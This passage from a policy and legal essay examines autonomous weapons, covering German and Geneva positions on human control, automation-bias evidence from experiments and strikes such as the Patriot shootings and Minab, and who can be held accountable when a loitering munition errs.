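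Wiegold and Sauer can cite the paper's overall conclusion, which leaves open where a person has to be involved, and its statement that a lost link does not by itself negate human control. They can also cite the requirement of a specific target, because a munition that re-identifies a tank after an operator has chosen it is close to what the conditions permit.

The passages conflict less than the two camps do. It is not enough for a human to start the operation and define the target, and the lost-link conditions list what else is required, such as a small area, a short time and reliable deactivation. Monroy's headline is too strong, since the article itself reports the finding that autonomous functions are not unlawful per se. Gohlke's accusation also goes too far. An army can buy a weapon with a risky mode and forbid its soldiers to use that mode, and the quoted passages do not require control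 until impact, which artillery crews do not have over their shells either.

But Sauer assumes a good deal with the phrase "used correctly". The brigade is in Lithuania to deter Russia, and in a war it would have to fight around farms, villages and roads full of people fleeing, unlike in a desert or on the high seas. An operator there could choose a specific tank and still be unable to predict who will be near it a few minutes later.

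The answer therefore depends on the mode of attack. If an operator marks a tank in an open field and the link fails seconds before impact, Sauer is very probably right. Monroy asks about a munition that circles for hours and dives onto a tank because the tank's shape, heat or sound matches a database entry. That use would fail the first two conditions anywhere, and would probably also fail the predictability test over inhabited land. The Bundeswehr has not made clear which of these modes it will allow in combat, so Gohlke's demand for disclosure is better founded than her accusation.

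### Germany's policy on human control

The German government has long said that a person must make the final decision to kill. In *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative outlet Correctiv, Eckert (2026) quotes the government's 2020 answer that a human must continue to decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon "with its limits and conditions".

In its April answer, the government distinguished weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects fully autonomous weapons, supports an international ban on them, and wants rules for weapons with autonomous functions. The ban would barely restrict the Bundeswehr, since hardly any army wants a weapon it cannot control. A munition that continues without a link to its operator could still count as under human control, because a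 person set its target and limits. Most of the choices about the HX-2 therefore depend on what the government means by control.

The defence ministry has since given a partial explanation. Table.Media's *AI in weapon systems* reported in November 2025 that the ministry was planning a policy document on AI to clarify how far weapons may operate without human control. The version now public commits Germany to context-appropriate human judgement and control, the phrase used in the Geneva drafts. It also distinguishes human control from human interaction, so a weapon can be under control while nobody is interacting with it.

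A ministry spokeswoman gave Correctiv two examples. Once a person had authorised them, a ship's defences could fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves. To rescue isolated soldiers, weapons could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions without further human interaction.

The ship is the easier case, at least against missiles and drones, though attack boats have people on board who may try to surrender. Suppressive fire is meant to keep enemy soldiers under cover, so it is aimed at places where people are. If an officer chooses a trench and the weapon fires at it for two minutes, this is much like ordinary machine-gun fire. If the weapon searches for enemy positions itself, it has to tell a trench full of soldiers from a cellar full of civilians, the kind of contextual judgement the parliamentary researchers say algorithms cannot make. The spokeswoman did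 not say which version she meant, or which decisions in an attack always require a person.

Eckert sees this as a broader idea of human control than before. He reports that Germany also pressed for more latitude in Geneva, where it argued that permanent direct control by a person is unnecessary. The evidence that Germany has changed its position is mixed. The ministry still says that humans decide whether to use force, much as the government did in 2020, but it now seems to accept that one human decision can cover more of what the weapon does afterwards. Germany's position in Geneva was not unusual either, since the July draft already stated that requiring control did not imply constant direct control.

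Some critics want a much stricter rule than the one the parliamentary researchers find in existing law. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, accuses Germany of keeping the door open to autonomous weapons, under a heading that demands that the whole military chain of force remain exclusively in human hands. Taken literally, this would forbid even the ship's defence against missiles, so it is a demand for new law.

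In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, published during the Geneva conference, the legal scholar Christian Marxsen (2026) considers the limits that international law and the German constitution set for these weapons. He argues that the concept of "relevant human control" still needs a more precise definition and that Germany should therefore work hard for international regulation. The Left Party had called for a binding ban and regulation in a motion due before parliament on 12 November, according to the Bundestag's *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026).

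Article 25 of the German constitution makes the general rules of international law part of federal law and places them above ordinary statutes. If the customary law of war requires a certain degree of human control in a given attack, the Bundeswehr must provide it whatever the ministry's AI policy says. Any control beyond that minimum that rests only on the policy is less secure, because the ministry can rewrite the policy.

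## When a person approves a strike: what the evidence says about real control

A decision-support system makes it easiest for the German government to keep its promise that a human decides on the use of force, because an officer approves each target and the army has a record of who did so. But an officer who approves whatever the system proposes has little control over the attack. To have real control, the officer must be able to recognise a bad proposal and have the time and authority to reject it.

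**Automation bias** is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. It can lead people to follow bad advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Accurate software may make the bias worse, because an officer who has approved two hundred sound proposals has little reason to look hard at the next one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

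Time pressure limits what an officer can check. Ten seconds is enough to see whether a proposal looks normal, but not to ask for a new satellite image. People who only monitor a machine also tend to lose situational awareness, their current understanding of what is happening around them. An operator who watches software track aircraft, rather than tracking them by hand, may not remember where each one came from and may have to work it out after an alarm sounds, when there is least time.

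### Experiments with aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

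People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that further knowledge corrects this.

The experiment is weaker evidence of blind trust than it seems, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants also had little to lose by taking advice, because they did barely better than chance on their own. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without a time limit, where guessing would average 2.5.

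For the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. If we count only trials with wrong advice and adjust for differences between the groups, the estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

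Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of software a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because the advice was correct in only about half of the trials and participants would have had to reject nearly all of that correct advice. The count seems to include trials in which a person's first answer already agreed with the advice, so there was nothing to change.

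The cadets' lower error rate is more convincing. They also switched almost twice as often when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, as a sensible user should. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Horowitz, who co-wrote both studies, has a stake in that conclusion because the Pentagon directive his office rewrote relies heavily on training.

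Neither experiment closely resembles approving a strike. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a proposed target usually sees the machine's answer first. The experiment with cadets also didn't test whether people miss something because the software failed to flag it.

Research outside the military suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing realistic versions of their own work showed much weaker bias or none. An officer is an expert with a great deal at stake, so it would be wrong to assume that officers approve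 every strike without scrutiny. However, the experts studied were not reviewing targets during a bombing campaign, so the finding may not apply to officers who are.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-known military case is the American Patriot air-defence system during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) also lists an incident on 25 March, when an American F-16 that had come under Patriot radar fired a missile at the radar, injuring nobody. According to Breaking Defense, two of the 11 Patriot launches in the war brought down allied aircraft.

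When the Tornado approached, Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, so they would fire at an incoming threat unless a person stopped them. The crew had about 60 seconds to decide, according to a 2004 report in The Times that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Some of the software came from an older system for intercepting nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile, but many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq.

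Automation bias was only part of the cause. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry also blamed the way the system classified targets, the rules for firing and the Tornado's failure to broadcast its identification signal. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, stressed training. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes him as saying that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

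The Navy jet is the more troubling case for anyone who wants a treaty to require human approval. After the Tornado's loss, the Army introduced safety measures to put people firmly in control, but a battery still shot down the jet ten days later. The crew presumably still relied on the same system for information about what was in the sky.

People can also reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that only gives the human the final decision would have prevented neither this disaster nor the loss of the Navy jet.

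### Gaza

Israel has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, that personnel sometimes spent only about 20 seconds reviewing a person Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers also said the army had accepted an error rate of about 10%. Common Dreams repeated both figures in its coverage of the Iran war.

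The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the account of approvals within seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

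If they are right, individual officers may have been more careful than the first reports suggested, but their control may still have been inadequate. An officer can spend an hour confirming that a file meets the required standard, but if that standard allows one wrong name in ten, the extra time does little for the people wrongly on the list. In that case, the choice of standard matters more than any single approval.

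### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence. Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that, according to senior US officials, the system helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. O'Connor writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Stop Killer Robots raised the reports of AI-enabled targeting at the expert group's session in March.

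A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer. A hundred officers splitting the targets around the clock would have had more than two hours for each, and military staffs prepare many targets before a war begins. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to Chatham House. No public record shows how long reviewers took or how many proposals they rejected.

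On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

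Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists. The site had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval compound, and a military database still listed it as a military facility. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main database. According to a summary by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), investigators blamed outdated images, flawed intelligence and overreliance on AI. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

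Maven's role is still in dispute. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that the system recommended the school as a target, while Pentagon officials say that it does not select targets independently. Accounts also differ on Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven. The Decoder mentions reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) says that it helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. The claim that AI led Israel to bomb a Tehran park because the park's name contains "police" is even weaker, since it is inferred from the name.

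Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. Minab therefore illustrates the problem better than the reports of 20-second approvals do. A conscientious officer could have read the whole file and still approved the strike, because the file was wrong. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to check another source, such as the school's website.

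If staff assumed that Maven would warn them about old data, they made a kind of error that the West Point experiment could not measure. But the database was wrong before Maven used it, and people using paper maps can also strike the wrong building. The evidence supports calling excessive reliance on AI a contributing cause, as the investigators reportedly did, but does not show that the school would have been safe without that reliance.

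### What training and design can do

Central Command has since tried to fix the problem with more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians are using a building. Staff also use more public information and recheck planned targets more thoroughly before a strike.

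These changes would probably have helped at Minab, where public images and a website showed a school. But the changes could also encourage officers to treat the lack of a warning as proof that a target is sound. Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases, so someone has to act on each warning.

Design can reduce this risk. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the most effective measures make users engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. An interface could, for example, ask an officer to describe a building from a recent image before it displays the software's label. The officer would then form an opinion first, as people did in the aircraft experiments. Explanations are less dependable, because simplistic or very demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation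 Bias* adds that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, so training cannot compensate for every badly designed interface.

Lawfare argues that the American military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment. That seems too optimistic, though the lack of commitment is clearly part of the problem. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also listed staffing cuts among the causes of the strike. Software loses much of its benefit when an army uses it to replace the people who would have checked its output.

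There is still no evidence that AI has made strikes safer in practice. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. He also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected the survivor's claim. It is still secret which strikes relied on Maven, so a rise in harm after its introduction is not proof that the software caused it.

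### Should the Geneva rules cover these systems?

Maven falls outside the September 2026 text's description of an autonomous weapon because it does not engage targets and a person formally chooses them. A cruise missile that then flies to the chosen coordinates is not autonomous in this sense either. The text does not specify how carefully people must determine a target for the exclusion in paragraph 25 to apply.

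This gives armies an easy way around the rules. Suppose a drone finds a vehicle, classifies it as hostile and attacks once an operator presses a button. If the operator always presses it within two seconds, the drone behaves much like an autonomous weapon but could fall outside the description. Under an earlier draft, from May 2025, states were to detect and reduce automation bias, but that bias may do the most damage in systems the text does not cover.

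Campaigners want rules for AI decision-support systems. A civil society coalition warned that a "human in the loop" could become a means of "rubber-stamping" killing (JURIST, *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards*, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked in August that treaty negotiations also address issues "currently not under discussion" in the expert group, though it did not name decision-support systems in that request.

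The case for leaving this software out is largely practical. The expert group's mandate concerns weapons, but the same software may also plan fuel deliveries and sort intelligence reports. Adding it would reopen a definition that took years to negotiate, and a single objection can block the result. A moratorium as broad as the one Human Rights Watch proposes could also stop an officer from using software that shows a supposed barracks is a school. Governments can also discuss the software in another forum. At separate UN talks in June, they heard from experts on military uses of AI, including targeting and decision-support systems, but the United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

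The practical objections are good reasons to keep most decision-support software out of the Geneva text, but they do not justify the two-second loophole. States could close it by specifying that a person determines a target only if they have the time and information to assess it. The text would still not cover officers who approve Maven's proposals, but they already have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Armies could record which sources these officers consult, how long they take and how many proposals they reject, which would make it easier to check whether they fulfil that duty.

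## The argument that a machine cannot be held accountable

Records of how an officer checked a target matter most when a strike has gone wrong and somebody has to answer for it. If an officer approved the target, investigators at least know whom to question first. With an autonomous weapon, nobody chose the particular object it destroyed. Many delegations and campaigners in Geneva therefore argued that people must keep control of these weapons, since no court can try a machine. Their various versions add up to the following argument:

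1. Law and blame address agents who can understand reasons and whom others can punish for ignoring them.
2. A machine is not such an agent.
3. Somebody must answer for each attack in war, so a person must.
4. A person can fairly answer only for what he or she could foresee and influence.
5. Accountability for an attack therefore requires a person who could foresee and influence it, which means human control.

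The demand that somebody answer for killing in war is old. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* traces it to the rules the jurist Francis Lieber wrote for Abraham Lincoln's army in 1863, under which killing had to remain the act of a morally responsible agent.

A machine is almost certainly not an agent that can be held accountable. A munition's software may contain a rule against striking ambulances, but it does not understand why the rule exists, and scrapping the munition would not deter other munitions. The law holds companies liable even though they cannot go to prison either, but a fine gives the people who run a company a reason to behave differently. A munition could not pay a fine, so someone else would have to.

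The premise about fairness causes more difficulty, because "answer for" can mean accepting punishment or paying compensation. It would be unjust to imprison someone for a death they could neither foresee nor prevent. But many legal systems make people who keep tigers or store explosives pay for the harm that results, even if they were careful. The argument therefore shows that punishment requires control, but not that compensation does.

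Foresight also comes in degrees. A gunner who shells a trench beside a school cannot know where each shell will land, but knows that some may stray and can fairly be held accountable for firing anyway. A commander who releases a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict at least knows that it is unpredictable. The worry that nobody can fairly be held accountable is therefore least convincing for the least predictable weapons, whose users are plainly reckless, and more convincing for a well-tested weapon that makes a rare mistake.

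The argument would also be circular if control were defined in terms of responsibility. The Bundestag researchers list the attribution of responsibility among the criteria for effective human control. If control requires that somebody is responsible, and responsibility requires that somebody has control, neither can be used to test for the other. In the fairness premise, control means the ability to foresee and influence an attack, which avoids this circle.

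### Who made the argument in Geneva

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the expert group on 4 March that meaningful accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control over weapons systems" (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). On 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Mozambique's delegate said that increased autonomy "should not create a gap in responsibility or accountability". Peru closely linked the clauses on accountability to those on human judgement and control.

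The ICRC relies less on this argument. Its August working paper urges states to ensure that warfare is "governed by humans, not machines", but mentions accountability as a requirement of human rights law when police use force. The ICRC's main argument for human control is that users need it to obey the law, which would hold even if no court could punish anyone afterwards.

The Geneva statements often merge two claims. The first, that machines cannot bear responsibility, is one almost nobody disputes. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* describes agreement on the group's guiding principles, including this one, as widespread but not unanimous. Even Russia, which opposes new restrictions, asked in September for the point to be stated more fully.

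The more controversial claim is that autonomous weapons leave a responsibility gap, meaning harm that no person can fairly or legally answer for because a machine's behaviour comes between human acts and the result. In den Bosch told Reuters in March that some want new rules to bridge such gaps, while the United States and Russia consider existing law sufficient, according to ThePrint. A rifle cannot bear responsibility either, but it leaves no gap because whoever pulls the trigger answers for the shot. Those who claim that autonomous weapons are different have to explain why no person can answer for the harm they cause in the same way.

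### The case for a responsibility gap

In his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote that the maker or operator of a machine normally answers for what it does because they know how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that learns changes its own rules as it works. Its maker cannot predict what it will do after months of experience, and its operator cannot inspect what it has learned, so neither has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that no one could fairly be blamed for what they do.

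This argument applies better to a weapon that keeps learning in the field than to one whose software is fixed after testing, though even a fixed weapon can meet conditions that its tests did not cover.

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and then rejected each candidate. The programmers are not to blame if they told the army about the weapon's limits, or if it makes choices they could not predict. Sparrow compared them to parents whose children have left their care. A commander might accept the risk of errors, as commanders do with long-range guns, but the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would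 be unethical, and compared them to child soldiers, whom adults cannot fully control but who are not fully responsible for what they do.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made the legal case in *Mind the Gap* (2015). A prosecutor could convict a commander who used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, but would struggle if the weapon killed them unexpectedly. The doctrine of command responsibility would not help much, because it concerns crimes by subordinates and a machine cannot commit a crime. Victims who sued would face the legal immunity of armed forces and, in the United States, often their suppliers' immunity too. According to the Future of Life Institute, the report found no plausible way to resolve the accountability problem and therefore called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons.

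### Replies

The usual reply is that the commander who deploys the weapon is accountable for what it does, because the commander decides where it goes and for how long, and can refuse to use it. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also suggests a remedy that he did not pursue. Thomas Lubanga, the first person the International Criminal Court convicted, went to prison for recruiting and using child soldiers, regardless of what the children did afterwards. States could make it a crime to use an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate, so that a prosecutor would not have to connect the commander's intentions with a particular death. Paragraph 32 of the Geneva text already prohibits such uses, but the text is not binding and creates no crime.

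Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that targeting mistakes will always leave accountability gaps. Replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, she also challenges the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. Accountability depends largely on why a mistake happened. If an army never tested a munition at night and a commander then used it at night, both are partly responsible for the error, even though neither chose the object it hit.

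Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, accepts that there is a gap in criminal law but does not think convictions should fill it. She expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations of the law of war without anybody acting intentionally or recklessly, and writes that in such cases no one "can--or should--be held criminally liable". She proposes making states liable for "war torts", serious violations for which victims could receive redress even if no individual is guilty. Tort law developed in a similar way when factories and railways began to injure people whom nobody had meant to hurt.

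Under strict liability, a state would have to pay for the harm even if its soldiers had done everything properly, whereas liability for negligence would require proof that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability would give the state a financial reason to buy reliable weapons. It would not satisfy people who want somebody to face moral blame, but that wish is hard to justify if nobody did anything wrong.

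Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, takes a position between these in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (March 2026). He considers the gap real because opaque software makes it hard to prove intent or negligence. Programmers may say they could not have anticipated a failure in combat, and the evidence against them may be classified. He also thinks the gap weakens deterrence, since commanders may use weapons more carelessly if nobody expects to answer for the results.

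Mako is less consistent about command responsibility. He writes that the doctrine "fails when applied to AWS" because it assumes human subordinates, but later calls it a key mechanism for holding commanders liable if they deploy a weapon with foreseeable and serious defects. The earlier statement is closer to the law. A commander who knowingly deploys a defective weapon may be guilty, but for their own decision, and a prosecutor would have to prove the crime's mental element. Calling this command responsibility wrongly suggests that the lower "should have known" standard applies to the weapon's mistakes.

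He also writes that it is difficult to attribute the acts of an unpredictable weapon to a state. This seems mistaken when soldiers launch the weapon. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and launching a munition is such an act. Proving that the launch broke the law is harder.

### A munition loses its link and destroys a bus

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films an armoured personnel carrier beside a country road. A commander authorises a strike, and an operator launches a loitering munition. Two minutes before impact, jamming cuts the operator's link to the munition. The carrier drives away, and a civilian bus stops near the same spot. The munition's software misidentifies the bus as the carrier, and the strike kills fourteen passengers.

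Suppose also that everyone had been reasonably careful. The munition had passed its legal review and made this kind of error about once in a thousand tests. The commander had kept the search area small and the search time short, roughly as the German parliamentary researchers' lost-link conditions suggest, and the reconnaissance footage had shown no civilians nearby.

Investigators would first have to find out what went wrong. Abou-Elias and Mauldin, of Women for Weapons Trade Transparency, list possible errors in the sensor, the code, the algorithmic process, the orders and the weapon's emergent behaviour. Investigators would suspect the manufacturer if a heat sensor was faulty, and the commander if the order was to search too large an area.

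The **operator** is the easiest person to identify, but hard to convict. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent to target civilians, and the operator meant to hit a military vehicle. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which its Red Cross commentary takes to include recklessness, or knowingly accepting a serious risk. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and many lawyers think recklessness is not enough. The operator did not intend to hit civilians and was not reckless. A national military court could punish a careless breach of duty, but the operator could not abort the attack once the link had failed.

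The answer might change if the operator had seen the bus approaching before the jamming began and ignored it, because the operator would then have had the knowledge and the means to prevent the deaths.

The commander ordered the strike and can be directly liable, but a conviction for a disproportionate attack under the Rome Statute would require knowledge that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive, and the commander expected no civilian harm. Command responsibility has a lower threshold. It covers a military commander who knew or should have known that subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes, and who failed to take reasonable steps. But it requires a crime by a subordinate. The operator committed none, and the munition's mistake does not count as one.

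The commander's position would be much worse if the manual had warned that the munition confused buses with armoured carriers once in twenty attempts, and the commander had sent it down a busy road anyway. A prosecutor could then argue recklessness. The commander would also have breached the duty to take precautions, although that breach is not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute.

The **programmer** is further from the attack. The International Criminal Court could convict a programmer of assisting a war crime only if there was such a crime and prosecutors proved that the programmer acted for the purpose of facilitating it. An ordinary bug does not meet this test. The programmer may also have written the code in peacetime, years before the conflict in which the army used it. Deliberate sabotage would be different, and some countries could prosecute gross negligence under their ordinary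 criminal law. At the expert group's meeting on 2 September, a speaker for IHLYI, an observer organisation, asked states to consider the liability of people who design, develop and test these weapons, where their conduct meets the applicable legal standard.

The **manufacturer** cannot be a defendant at the International Criminal Court, which tries only natural persons. The bus passengers' families could sue for product liability, which in many countries requires proof that a defect caused the harm, but not proof of intent or carelessness. It is doubtful whether one error in a thousand is a defect, because every sensor makes some errors and the company had disclosed the rate to the army. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision also lets military suppliers escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them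 and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. If the company had hidden bad test results, it would lose much of this protection.

The state is the most promising defendant, because its responsibility does not depend on any soldier's criminal intent. The operator and the commander belong to its armed forces, so their acts count as its own. But the state is responsible only if it broke a rule, as it would have if the commander could feasibly have checked the road again and did not, or if the army had skipped a required review. If everyone took reasonable care, the state might not have broken any rule, because lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake about a target's identity violates the rule of distinction.

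Even if the state broke the law, the families may have nowhere to sue. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity in Italian courts, even for atrocities by German forces during the Second World War. The families' own government could bring a claim against the attacking state, but it would need a court with jurisdiction or the attacking state's cooperation. Many victims receive at most a voluntary payment.

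The bus case therefore leaves a narrower gap than Sparrow described. No one is guilty of a crime, and possibly no one has to pay. But if the commander knew of a high risk or the company hid one, someone can be held responsible.

The gap in criminal law predates autonomous weapons, and the result might be much the same if a human crew had made the mistake. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted nobody, and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

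But they can make it matter more. An army that launches ten thousand munitions, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of this error, should expect about ten such mistakes. The officials who accept that error rate can foresee that some launch will probably kill the passengers of a bus, even though no commander can foresee which one. Those officials should then bear most of the responsibility, but prosecutors rarely consider them because war crimes law focuses on individual attacks.

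Armies can hold people accountable without criminal trials. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dickinson (2018) stresses that administrative accountability is important and overlooked. In the bus case, an internal inquiry could lead the army to withdraw the munition, retrain its users or remove an official who had accepted poor test results, without proving a crime. But an army investigating itself may protect its senior officers, and it need not give the families anything. Governments are also working on accountability outside the CCW. According to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, Canada leads a working group on it under a non-binding declaration that the United States developed and 54 states have endorsed.

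### The risk of blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite danger, that someone will be blamed for something they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

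One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had left them with little practice for such an emergency. Public accounts that focused on pilot error missed much of the automation's role.

The operator in the bus case is in a similar position. The launch record contains the operator's name, and the last video before the jamming may show something that looks obvious afterwards, such as a bus far down the road. It is much easier to accuse the operator of missing it than to work out which of several hundred engineers, testers and officials should have prevented the error. Automation bias adds to the risk that the operator is blamed, since the software may have encouraged the operator to trust a target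 that later looks doubtful.

A rule that only requires a human to be accountable could make matters worse, because an army could comply by assigning a junior soldier to each launch and blaming that soldier whenever something went wrong. The fairness premise should prevent this, because it requires that the accountable person could foresee and influence the attack. A soldier who lacked the information or authority to stop the attack is the wrong person to punish, even if that soldier launched the weapon.

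### What the September text does

The expert group's adopted report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, which in den Bosch listed among its main contents at the preparatory meeting a week later. These measures go back to the group's December draft. Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The draft also requires states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

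The sentence on machines changed slightly in the revision of 3 September, which called people "responsible" and said that "accountability" cannot be transferred. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Russia wanted both words in both places. The American delegate asked for time to reflect, because delegations disagreed about whether "accountable" meant the same as "responsible" or referred to holding people to account for violations. The difference matters in the bus case, where the state and the commander were responsible throughout, in the sense that the law's duties applied to them. If they breached none of those duties, there is no violation to hold them to account for.

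Under this sentence, a government could not excuse itself by saying that the munition selected the bus and so no person is accountable. But the sentence makes people responsible for their *decisions*, and nobody decided to attack the bus. Even if the commander accepted full responsibility for deciding to strike an armoured carrier, the families would be no better off.

The wording also became narrower. The December draft covered decisions "with regard to LAWS" and said that states should consider responsibility across the weapon's entire life cycle. The sentence in den Bosch read out on 3 September covered decisions about the *use* of these weapons. This wording fits commanders and operators, but it applies less clearly to the programmer, the manufacturer or the official who accepted the error rate.

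The human chain of command is more useful in practice. If an army documents it properly, investigators can find out who authorised the launch, who set the search area and who approved the munition for use near roads. No delegation objected to this clause when in den Bosch asked for comments on 3 September. But the clause creates no new crime and does not lower the mental element required for an existing one. On Turkey's reading of the "must" clauses, it adds no new duty either.

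The provisions on investigating incidents became weaker. The December text required states to ensure effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations and acting on them. The revision of 3 September no longer mentioned investigation, reporting or action, and Britain pointed out that the sentence now seemed to lack an object. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch had explained that morning that he wanted to keep the essence without interfering in internal matters.

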